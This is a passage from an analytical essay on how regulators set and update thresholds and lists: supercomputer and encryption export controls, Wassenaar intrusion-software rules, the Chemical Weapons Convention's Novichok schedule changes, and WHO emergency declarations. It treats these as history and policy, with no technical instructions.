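Every dangerous use also has a minimum speed, below which the work takes too long to be worth doing. Uses with a minimum below *L* are already lost, because hostile countries can get the computers for them. The upper bound, *U*, is the lowest minimum among the uses that remain. A threshold *T* is then reasonable if

*L* ≤ *T* ≤ *U*.

If officials set the threshold below *L*, companies lose time and sales while the buyers get their computers anyway. If they set it above *U*, they allow a military use that they could still have prevented.

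The researchers estimated *F* by looking at computers built in Russia, China and India. India's Param 8600 of 1992 attracted attention as the first supercomputer from a developing country. Its peak speed was 1.5 billion arithmetic operations per second, or very roughly 1,500 Mtops. But by 1995, mass-market Western machines had overtaken almost everything these countries had made, so *W* set the lower bound.

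*W* took more judgement, since no computer is perfectly controllable or uncontrollable. Small machines are easier to move than large ones. A maker can keep track of a dozen installations but not tens of thousands, and it loses track of machines sold through dealers. Some models were also easy to upgrade. A buyer could get a basic Silicon Graphics Challenge that fell below the control threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then switch it off and add processors until it was well above the threshold. Several thousand of these machines were in use. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale, once many are in use and a second-hand market has developed.

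For the upper bound, they interviewed people who ran military computing projects and asked for the least powerful machine that could do each job. They also used Defense Department data on hundreds of other projects. Controls could no longer block many of these uses. Many design and testing tasks needed fewer than 1,000 Mtops, and a country could design a first-generation nuclear weapon with computers that nobody could control. Codebreakers could split their work among ordinary machines. Of the uses that controls could still affect, one group started at about 7,000 Mtops and included submarine-detecting sensors and radar imaging. Another started at about 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations.

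| Date | Lower bound (Mtops) | Upper bound (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | About 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | About 7,000 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | About 10,000 |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | Over 16,000 | Above both groups of uses |

The upper bound rises in the table because each time the lower bound passes the speed that one group of uses needs, the next group sets the upper bound. Military work does not become more demanding, and the minimum speed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Since the upper bound is by definition above the lower one, the two can cross only in the sense that the lower bound passes the last use worth protecting.

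In 1995 officials could therefore defend any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 Mtops. The lower end, which a cautious official might choose, would cover everything that could be controlled. The higher end would stay valid for longer and reduce security only slightly, because Goodman and colleagues found very few uses between 4,000 and 7,000 Mtops. It would also earn American companies little at first, since they had sold only a few dozen machines at that speed.

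The method's merit is that critics can see which number to dispute, and several of the numbers were shaky. The researchers had about three months, and they described hard data on military computing needs as inadequate and often non-existent. Their minimum speeds came from Americans used to good equipment, but scientists with poor computers may find cleverer ways to manage. If machines became uncontrollable after one year rather than two, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops would start to go out of date in 1996. Mtops was also a crude proxy, since two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a particular problem.

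The hardest question was how to treat clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. They did very well on jobs that divide into independent parts, but badly on tasks such as weather prediction, in which the parts must constantly exchange data. The study therefore did not use clusters to set the lower bound. This was sensible in 1995, but clusters soon undermined the whole system.

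### A thousandfold increase

*Building on the Basics* formed much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, according to Georgia Tech's entry for the study. From January 1996, civilian buyers in some 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel, could get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, which was the top of the range the study supported. The limit for military buyers in the same countries was 2,000, less than half the study's lower bound, so by the study's reasoning a determined buyer could get round it. Russia soon obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules. Moving them to a civilian centre took two years of negotiation.

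| Announced | Licence needed above (Mtops) | Multiple of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | 63 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

From 1996 on, these figures are for Russia, China and the other countries in the same group. The threshold was still 195 in February 1994, and from then until January 2002 it doubled about every ten months on average, though the increases were very uneven. Goodman and colleagues had wanted a review at least once a year, but the threshold did not change for three and a half years after January 1996. They had forecast that the lower bound would overtake the civilian threshold in 1997. In November 1997 Congress made increases harder by requiring the President to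 report on foreign availability, on every military use of the newly freed computers and on the effect on national security.

In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found the controls still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, that hostile countries would really pursue, and that required computers whose export could be controlled.

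Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from the auditing office of Congress, found that clusters of uncontrolled computers could reach about 70,000 Mtops, well above the new limit of 28,000. GAO called the control system ineffective. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because its owners have to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer maker's software would do. A cluster rated at 70,000 Mtops was therefore less useful than a single machine with the same rating.

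In January 2001 Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 Mtops, the speed officials expected clusters to reach by the end of that year, and proposed to end nearly all controls on computer hardware. *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin 2001), GAO's testimony to the Senate, reported that computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study. The bounds came about as close to crossing as they are likely to in a real case. By the Stanford reasoning, this was a reason to give up the hardware threshold, because it had almost nothing left to protect.

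Westin drew a different lesson, because the administration hadn't shown that every other way of controlling hardware would fail, and the controls on military software that were to replace the threshold did not yet exist. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed, which gave officials a chance to object. The government received 3,764 notices between February 1998 and September 2000. The Commerce Department told the seller to apply for a licence in 204 cases, and 165 of those applications were not approved. That number probably overstates how many dangerous sales officials stopped, because they denied only 12 applications and returned the other 153, some merely for missing information.

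The increase to 190,000 Mtops began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The administration told Congress that ten manufacturers would be selling computers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. So the main evidence that nobody could control the computers came from the companies that wanted to sell them. GAO showed that the government had stopped measuring its own lower bound, but not that the computers were dangerous in the wrong hands.

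Even then the threshold stayed in force, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law behind it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, so an office worker might be using a machine that would have needed a licence for export to Russia eight years earlier. Wassenaar members replaced Mtops with a different measure of speed in December 2005, and the United States returned to performance thresholds in 2022 to control AI chips.

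### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The threshold here was the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

Officials worried about what foreign governments might calculate with computers. They worried about encryption because American intelligence agencies could no longer read the messages of foreign governments and criminals who used strong versions of it. An exportable product therefore had to be weak enough for the agencies to break, yet strong enough to protect customers from everyone else. From 1992, American companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States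 and a 40-bit version abroad.

The gap between those two requirements closed as computers improved. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Linked machines had made 40-bit encryption useless, just as they had made codebreaking useless as a basis for the computer threshold. By then the government had agreed to allow exports of 56-bit products if their makers worked on ways for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

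Longer keys would have solved the customers' problem, but the agencies could not have broken them. Officials also could not keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could already get it from programmers outside the United States. American companies were losing sales, and some researchers were challenging the controls in court as limits on free speech. In December 1998 Wassenaar members lifted controls on most products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit later that year.

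The weak products outlasted the rule. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using short "export-grade" keys that programmers had never removed. The harm from a needless drug control can end when officials lift it, but this control left a flaw in software that people were still using fifteen years later.

### Intrusion software

According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, export controls assume that governments know whom to target, can control the movement of technology and can define the items to be controlled. Computers and encryption had mainly challenged the assumption about movement, but the main difficulty with hacking software was defining it.

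Around 2012 researchers traced spyware from European companies to attacks on activists in countries such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The companies said they sold only to governments, but those were the sales that worried human rights groups. In December 2013 Wassenaar members agreed to control the tools behind such spyware, along with systems for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale.

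Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement began by defining "intrusion software". It had to be designed to escape detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, and it had to either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. They also controlled the "technology required for the development of intrusion software", in the official wording that Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* reproduces. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone would not need a licence. The control applied to the whole class of tools, regardless of who had made a tool or why.

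People who defend computers said that the description fitted their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with tools that generate and deliver exploits. These tools have to get past the same protections as a spy's tools, or the test would be worthless. The control on technology caused the most alarm because it could cover the explanation a researcher sends a manufacturer to help it fix a flaw.

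A reasonable reply was that a licence requirement isn't a ban, and that export rules generally exempt material anyone can read. But that exemption created an odd incentive, because a researcher would need no licence to post an exploit on the open internet but might need one to privately warn a foreign manufacturer. Criminals may also find the same flaw while the researcher waits for a licence.

The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, missed its own September 2014 date for a draft, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). It published one on 20 May 2015 and invited comments. The bureau usually issues a final rule without this step, as it did the next day with *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation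 and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), which put into force changes that Wassenaar members had agreed a year after the hacking controls.

The draft was stricter than many companies had expected. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, they would need a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada. Many of these products contained encryption, and security companies had been exporting them under the encryption rules relaxed in 2000. The law firm Steptoe warned that the draft would rule out most licence exceptions, including the one for encryption.

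More than 250 comments arrived, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers worked in many countries and an email about a flaw from one office to another could count as an export. Companies had a commercial interest in saying this, but independent researchers with nothing to sell made the same point, and the wording supported them. The comments were useful because they described ordinary tasks, such as reporting a bug or sharing a sample of malicious code during an attack, and showed how the text would apply to each. A government expert could check these claims without trusting the people who made them.

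The bureau did not turn the draft into a final rule. It could have written a less strict American version, but the problem lay in the text that 41 governments had agreed, and in early 2016 the Obama administration said it would try to renegotiate that text. Private security specialists, including Katie Moussouris, joined the American delegation. The members failed to agree on the main changes at the December 2016 plenary, but did agree a year later.

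The 2017 text kept the definition of intrusion software almost unchanged but narrowed the controls built on it. Members changed the broad phrases about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes how someone runs spyware on a victim's device. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also excluded some tools that only deliver software updates with the owner's permission. The exemptions depend on what someone is doing with the technology, which was largely absent from the 2013 text. A dishonest seller might therefore try to pass off a sale as disclosure, but that risk seems smaller than the harm of slowing repairs.

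Outside comment thus fixed the control's worst fault without defeating its purpose. European governments could meanwhile use the original version against spyware sellers, and in 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence that had let one of them, Hacking Team, export widely outside the EU. But the correction took four years, largely because the comments came so late. Wassenaar members negotiate in private, and few of the affected researchers seem to have seen the wording before the plenary adopted it. Members could have changed the draft in 2013 with one more round of editing, but changing the agreed text took a new consensus, and the American rule that followed from it did not come into force until March 2022.

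## 1993 to 2020: chemical weapons schedules and their first change

Software that falls outside the wording of an export list usually needs no licence, so a badly drafted entry leaves a gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this problem by keeping its ban separate from its schedules. The ban covers any toxic chemical held to poison people or animals. The schedules only determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. A government that develops a new nerve agent as a weapon therefore breaks the treaty even if no schedule lists it and no inspector is looking for it.

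The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It has 193 members, almost every country in the world. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

### A ban on purposes

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

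The condition about quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory can plausibly claim to need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a tonne.

Chlorine shows how the rule works for an ordinary product. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and it is in none of the schedules. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It had to give up its declared chemical weapons but could still obtain chlorine. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports that most of the later chemical attacks in the civil war used chlorine. All these attacks violated the treaty, but the ban gave nobody a reason to stop an ordinary delivery of chlorine beforehand.

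Costanzi, a chemist, still counts Syria as a success for the treaty, because 38 chemical attacks killed 1,444 people before Syria joined and 311 attacks killed 517 afterwards. But most of the earlier deaths came from the attack on Ghouta, so the figures mainly show that no attack on that scale happened again.

Governments can also disagree about which purposes are permitted. In 2021 the members decided that law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, does not include spraying people with drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as opioids.

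### Three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". It also gives guidelines for deciding which toxic chemicals, and which of their ingredients, belong in each schedule.

| Schedule | Danger | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it poses a high risk, for example because it closely resembles a listed agent | Little or none |
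| 2 | It poses a significant risk because it is toxic enough to be a weapon or important in making one | Industry does not produce it in large quantities |
| 3 | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it is toxic enough to be one or important in making one | Industry may produce it in large quantities |

The schedules sort chemicals by usefulness as much as by toxicity. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because factories need it to make plastics. The guidelines contain no figures for toxicity, and governments need only take the criteria "into account".

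A chemical's resemblance to a listed agent counts as evidence for controlling it, as resemblance did in the American case against MDMA. This reasoning is easier to defend for chemical weapons because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for such a chemical, so *C*, the harm from a needless restriction, is small.

Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to the strictest rules. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a country may carry out declarable work on these chemicals at one small production facility, one facility for protective purposes, and others for research or medicine. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins there, report its plans before each year and its actual work afterwards, and admit inspectors. It must also report any transfer of the chemicals to another country. Laboratories that make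 less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine don't have to declare anything.

### Why the schedules stood still

Governments did not change the schedules between 1997 and 2019, although some knew of a serious omission. Starting in the 1970s, Soviet chemists had secretly developed a group of nerve agents now known as Novichoks. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the treaty. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they did not want to expose their intelligence sources and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agent would help others make it.

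The second fear applies to any public list of dangerous things, because a would-be poisoner can read the same entries that companies use to learn what to look for.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. By the end of the 2000s Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, had published what he said were the agents' structures. OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but could not confirm his account or the others in print, which contradicted one another. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle's 2022 study for the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, found that even in early 2018 the open literature contained no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, how to detect them or how to treat victims. The governments that knew most had therefore kept the information from the treaty's own scientists and from most of the doctors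 who might have to treat victims.

The omission probably seemed less urgent because the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. But a country that kept a small stock had no schedule entry to declare it under, and inspectors had no reference data to recognise it with.

### Salisbury and the first proposal

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Nine days later Britain told the Executive Council, the 41 governments that oversee the OPCW's work between its annual conferences, that the poison was a Novichok. It said Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, whether on purpose or through losing control of its nerve agents, and had failed for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected all of these claims.

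OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In its report of 12 April, the OPCW did not use the word Novichok or say who was responsible. On 30 June two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

Guatemala suggested changing the schedules at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia itself asked the Director-General to draft a change. But Article XV lets only member states propose changes, whereas the drug treaties let WHO open a case. The Director-General could only ask the Scientific Advisory Board for a review. The Board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks and recommended that governments consider whether to list them. On 16 October, seven months after the Salisbury attack, the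 United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1.

An amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass a special conference, where a single vote against defeats it, and then be ratified by every state that voted for it. Changes to the schedules follow a quicker route, which the treaty reserves for technical and administrative matters.

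| Step under Article XV | Time allowed | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A state submits the proposal, and the Director-General circulates it | None set | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council recommends approval or rejection | 90 days after receiving the proposal | 14 January 2019 |
| States may object to the recommendation | 90 days | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
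| If a state has objected, the Conference decides | Next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The Director-General notifies members | None set | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

A recommendation to reject also becomes final unless a state objects. At the Conference, members try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail, so no single government has the veto it would have under the Wassenaar consensus rule.

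The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it. If Russia had not objected within the next 90 days, the schedule would have included the Novichoks from about October 2019, but its objection delayed the change by roughly eight months.

### Russia's rival list

By then Russia had a proposal of its own, submitted on 29 November 2018. It had five parts:

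1. a small subset of one of the two families in the joint proposal;
2. a single agent from the other family;
3. one further Novichok that the joint proposal left out;
4. two families of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons;
5. a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

Four of the package's five parts raised no technical difficulty, but OPCW staff judged that the fifth did not fit the guidelines for Schedule 1. According to a Canadian diplomat cited in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), Russia refused to remove the fifth part, and on 25 February 2019 the Council rejected the whole package. The Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes". Canada's ambassador said that Russia wanted to distract attention from the use of Novichok.

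On 9 April, near the end of the 90 days, Russia objected to the Council's approval of the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the three Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In August the US Commerce Department asked companies how the additions in both proposals would affect legitimate business. Their answers could still influence the international text, unlike with the hacking controls.

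In September Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus and, as Kelle recounts, with a single stroke of the gavel. The wording probably helped, because it let Russia support both without admitting anything. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, mentions Salisbury and Amesbury but never names Russia as a suspect or uses the word Novichok. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the Russian proposal, does not mention the attacks.

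Politics clearly affected when the members acted, and Russia may well have included the carbamates to draw attention to American research. But the process does not look captured, because everything that entered the schedule had passed the same technical review, and the part that failed it stayed out. The rivalry was also useful, because the final list covered agents that neither side had proposed alone.

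### Families and single molecules

The two proposals differed most in breadth. Russia's version covered seven molecules from the two Novichok families. The Western version covered some 300 billion, according to Kelle, even before counting certain variants. Russia complained that many of these might not be very toxic, and nobody could have tested more than a tiny fraction of them.

The broad version was a class-wide control, like the later bans on whole families of drugs, so it could cover variants that a weapons programme had kept secret. It also revealed less, because describing a family does not identify the members that work best as weapons.

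The evidence for adding Novichoks to the treaty's strictest schedule was thinner than one might expect. The Salisbury poisoning proved that someone had used one of these agents as a weapon, but the case for controlling the others rested mostly on their similarity to it. Costanzi and Koblentz note that published reports put the toxicity of Novichoks at or above that of VX, one of the deadliest older nerve agents, while some recent computer models estimate that it is lower. The Conference did not need to settle how toxic they were, because they had no known peaceful use.

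Broad families are hard to apply in practice, however, because a customs officer needs to know chemistry to tell whether an unfamiliar molecule belongs to one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* looked for a searchable database that non-chemists could use, and found that no single tool did the job. OPCW has since put its handbook online with a search function. According to National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the 2024 edition contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals, 84 of them from the new Schedule 1 entries. That number is tiny compared with 300 billion, which suggests that companies and officials will seldom encounter most of the chemicals the entries cover.

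A family can also include chemicals that industry uses. Costanzi's example is textile plants that work with certain flame retardants. These chemicals belong to a large, older family in the schedules, so the OPCW spends time inspecting the plants even though they seem to pose no threat. In 2023 the United States proposed lighter checks for that family. Costanzi wants to narrow such families and replace some single-chemical entries with families.

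### What the change left unsettled

Costanzi and Koblentz called the decisions of November 2019 "a victory for diplomacy and international cooperation". But Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until the end of that year, asked whether the change had resolved the dispute over compliance or only "temporarily masked" it.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW identified a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but was in none of the schedules. One of those two entries, for the single extra Novichok from Russia's list, covers only that molecule and not related ones. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged members to list another family of Novichoks, and the Navalny agent seems to fall into the gap they described.

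The agent was still illegal, but this did not help establish who had used it. Russia suggested that the OPCW send a team but never let the visit take place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to explain. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. Members could have demanded a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool, but had not done so when Kelle wrote. Kelle doubted that an inspection would prove who was responsible and expected it to deepen the political split.

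The new entries also did little to address Britain's original complaint that Russia had failed to declare an old weapons programme. Countries did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed the Novichoks. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia had nothing there to declare under the new entries.

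Kelle's doubt therefore seems justified, although Costanzi and Koblentz were praising something else, the members' ability to update their rules during a bitter dispute. The change gave inspectors a legal basis to ask about Novichoks and gave laboratories a reason to share reference data, but it could not make a government answer an accusation. Kelle suggested that members use their May 2023 review conference to reaffirm that the general purpose criterion covers assassinations as well as war. That conference ended without an agreed final document, as the one in 2018 had.

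### Lists and AI-aided chemistry

*The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025), an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI makes slow updates to the schedules more dangerous. The new entries came into force 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Software that chemists use to design medicines can also suggest poisons, or ingredients for them, that match no entry, and language models make such software easier for people with less training to use. Jogalekar thinks that even a small increase in successful attempts to make nerve agents at home could do serious harm, but does not predict a wave of them.

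OPCW's advisers share part of this concern. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of 15 experts warns that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The group also says AI could help anticipate threats that the schedules do not cover, and recommends that OPCW and its members draw up a list of warning signs of misuse.

Costanzi points out that the treaty's general purpose criterion prohibits all chemical weapons, "present and future", so a poison designed with AI becomes illegal as soon as someone develops it into a weapon. Jogalekar's worry, however, is about detection. A country must declare its work on a Schedule 1 chemical even if nobody suspects it of anything, but work on an unlisted chemical usually comes to light only if somebody suspects a forbidden purpose. AI therefore makes the inspection system easier to avoid.

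Jogalekar wants the OPCW to keep "living lists", updated continually with the help of AI, and to judge chemicals more by their effect on the body than by their structure. The disagreement over Novichoks is a reason for caution. If computer models conflict with published reports about agents that chemists have made, their predictions about molecules that nobody has made deserve even less trust. A long list of predicted poisons could also add to the needless checks that Costanzi complains about.

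Publishing a list of the most promising new poisons would be a greater problem, because it would spread the kind of knowledge that Western governments withheld in the 1990s. The OPCW could share the list only with its inspectors and laboratories, who would then know what to test for, but companies and customs officers could not check chemicals against it.

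## 2005 to 2020: when the WHO declares an international emergency

Other countries need to know about an epidemic to protect themselves, but the government that learns of an outbreak first often has reasons to keep quiet. In November 2002, people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, by which time it had 305 cases. SARS went on to kill 774 people, more than half of them outside mainland China.

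The International Health Regulations of the time did not require China to report SARS, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members adopted new Regulations in May 2005, which came into force in June 2007. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders, even if nobody has yet identified the cause.

### When a country must report

Under the 2005 Regulations, health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If it may amount to an international emergency, they must notify WHO within another 24 hours. Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flow chart for deciding. A country must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype, even if there is only one case. For other events, officials answer four questions:

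1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the country must report the event. This standard of evidence is low, which makes sense because a report only starts an inquiry. The question about travel and trade is odd, though, because it counts the risk of restrictions as a reason to report, and that risk is also the main reason a government might not want to.

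The Regulations contain no penalty for a government that fails to report, but they let WHO use other sources, such as news reports and doctors abroad, and ask that government to confirm the information. The government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

### Who declares the emergency

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. None of these three criteria has a numerical threshold, and the Regulations do not define "extraordinary".

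Among other tasks, the Emergency Committee advises on whether an event is an emergency and when the emergency is over (WHO, 2023). Article 12 of the Regulations requires the Director-General to consider information from the affected country, the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and "interference with international traffic" before deciding.

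Since the recommendations that follow a declaration do not bind countries, most of its power comes from the attention it attracts.

### The new coronavirus on 22 January 2020

The Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. The facts known that day show how the two tests work.

| Test | Question | Facts on 22 January | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 | Serious impact? | Patients had died of pneumonia, and health workers were infected | Yes |
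| Annex 2 | Unusual or unexpected? | The virus was new and its source unknown | Yes |
| Annex 2 | Significant risk of international spread? | Travellers had carried it to Thailand, Japan and South Korea | Yes |
| Annex 2 | Significant risk of restrictions? | Some airports were screening arrivals, and the New Year holiday was about to begin in China | Probably |
| PHEIC | Extraordinary event? | A new virus was passing between people | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
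| PHEIC | Risk to other countries through spread? | It had already spread | Yes |
| PHEIC | Potentially requires a coordinated response? | Countries needed shared data, tests and advice | Yes |

China clearly had a duty to report, and had been giving WHO information since early January. The event also seems to have met the definition of an emergency. But the committee was divided, and that day it advised that the event was not an emergency.

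Hesitant members could point out that nobody knew how easily the virus spread between people, and that the cases abroad were travellers. But the word "potentially" allows for such uncertainty. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) argues that WHO failed to interpret and apply the legal criteria properly. A better defence of the hesitant members is that a literal reading would also turn many smaller outbreaks into emergencies, so "extraordinary" must mean something stricter, but if it does, nobody had written down how much stricter.

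### What the committees wrote

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined how earlier committees had used the criteria, based on the official statements from all 66 meetings held since the Regulations came into force. The meetings concerned nine events.

| Event | First meeting | Meetings reviewed | Declared an emergency? |
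|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 9 | Yes, at the first meeting |
| MERS, a coronavirus disease | July 2013 | 10 | No |
| Polio | April 2014 | 22 | Yes, after the first meeting |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | 9 | Yes, after the first meeting |
| Zika | February 2016 | 5 | Yes, at the first meeting |
| Yellow fever | May 2016 | 2 | No |
| Ebola in Congo, ninth outbreak | May 2018 | 1 | No |
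| Ebola in Congo, tenth outbreak | October 2018 | 6 | Yes, at the fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | 2 | Yes, at the second meeting |

For each statement, the researchers recorded which of the three legal criteria it gave as a reason, explicitly or implicitly, and the wording used. They also recorded five other factors: sustained community spread, gaps in knowledge or experience, an upcoming mass gathering, a threat to the eradication of a disease, and a difficult setting for the response.

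They found that committees often did not explain which criteria an event had met. In its first statement, the Zika committee recommended a declaration without mentioning any of the three criteria. The yellow fever committee acknowledged a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration.

Committees also drew different conclusions from similar facts. They cited how little was known about the virus as one reason H1N1 and Zika were extraordinary, yet never called MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, although both diseases were caused by new viruses. The polio committee cited the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca in Saudi Arabia, as a reason to continue the polio emergency. The MERS committee did not count the Hajj as adding to the risk of spread, even though most MERS cases were in Saudi Arabia.

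Committees treated the need for a coordinated international response as a reason to declare an emergency over H1N1, polio and West African Ebola. But in Congo's ninth Ebola outbreak, the committee decided that a declaration was unnecessary because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". This is a sensible reason to stay calm, but the definition depends on whether an event needs a coordinated response, not on whether it already has one.

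Some of the committees' reasons fell outside the criteria. The polio committee argued that the world was close to eradicating the disease and that complacency might prevent it. It recommended continuing the emergency at each of its next 21 meetings, so the emergency had lasted six years when Mullen and colleagues wrote. The three-month limit on recommendations evidently did not make the declaration temporary. Other committees worried that a declaration would provoke harmful restrictions on trade and travel. Mullen and colleagues argue that committees have no authority to consider this and should judge only the technical evidence.

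Their coding required some judgement. They coded the MERS committee as implying a need for a coordinated international response because it had urged sectors to collaborate "among themselves and internationally", but a health agency might put that phrase in almost any statement. They also coded whether a response "was required", although under the Regulations an event need only potentially require one. This stricter test probably makes the refusals look more consistent with the law than they were. The contrast between Zika and yellow fever does not depend on either choice.

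### What a statement cannot reveal

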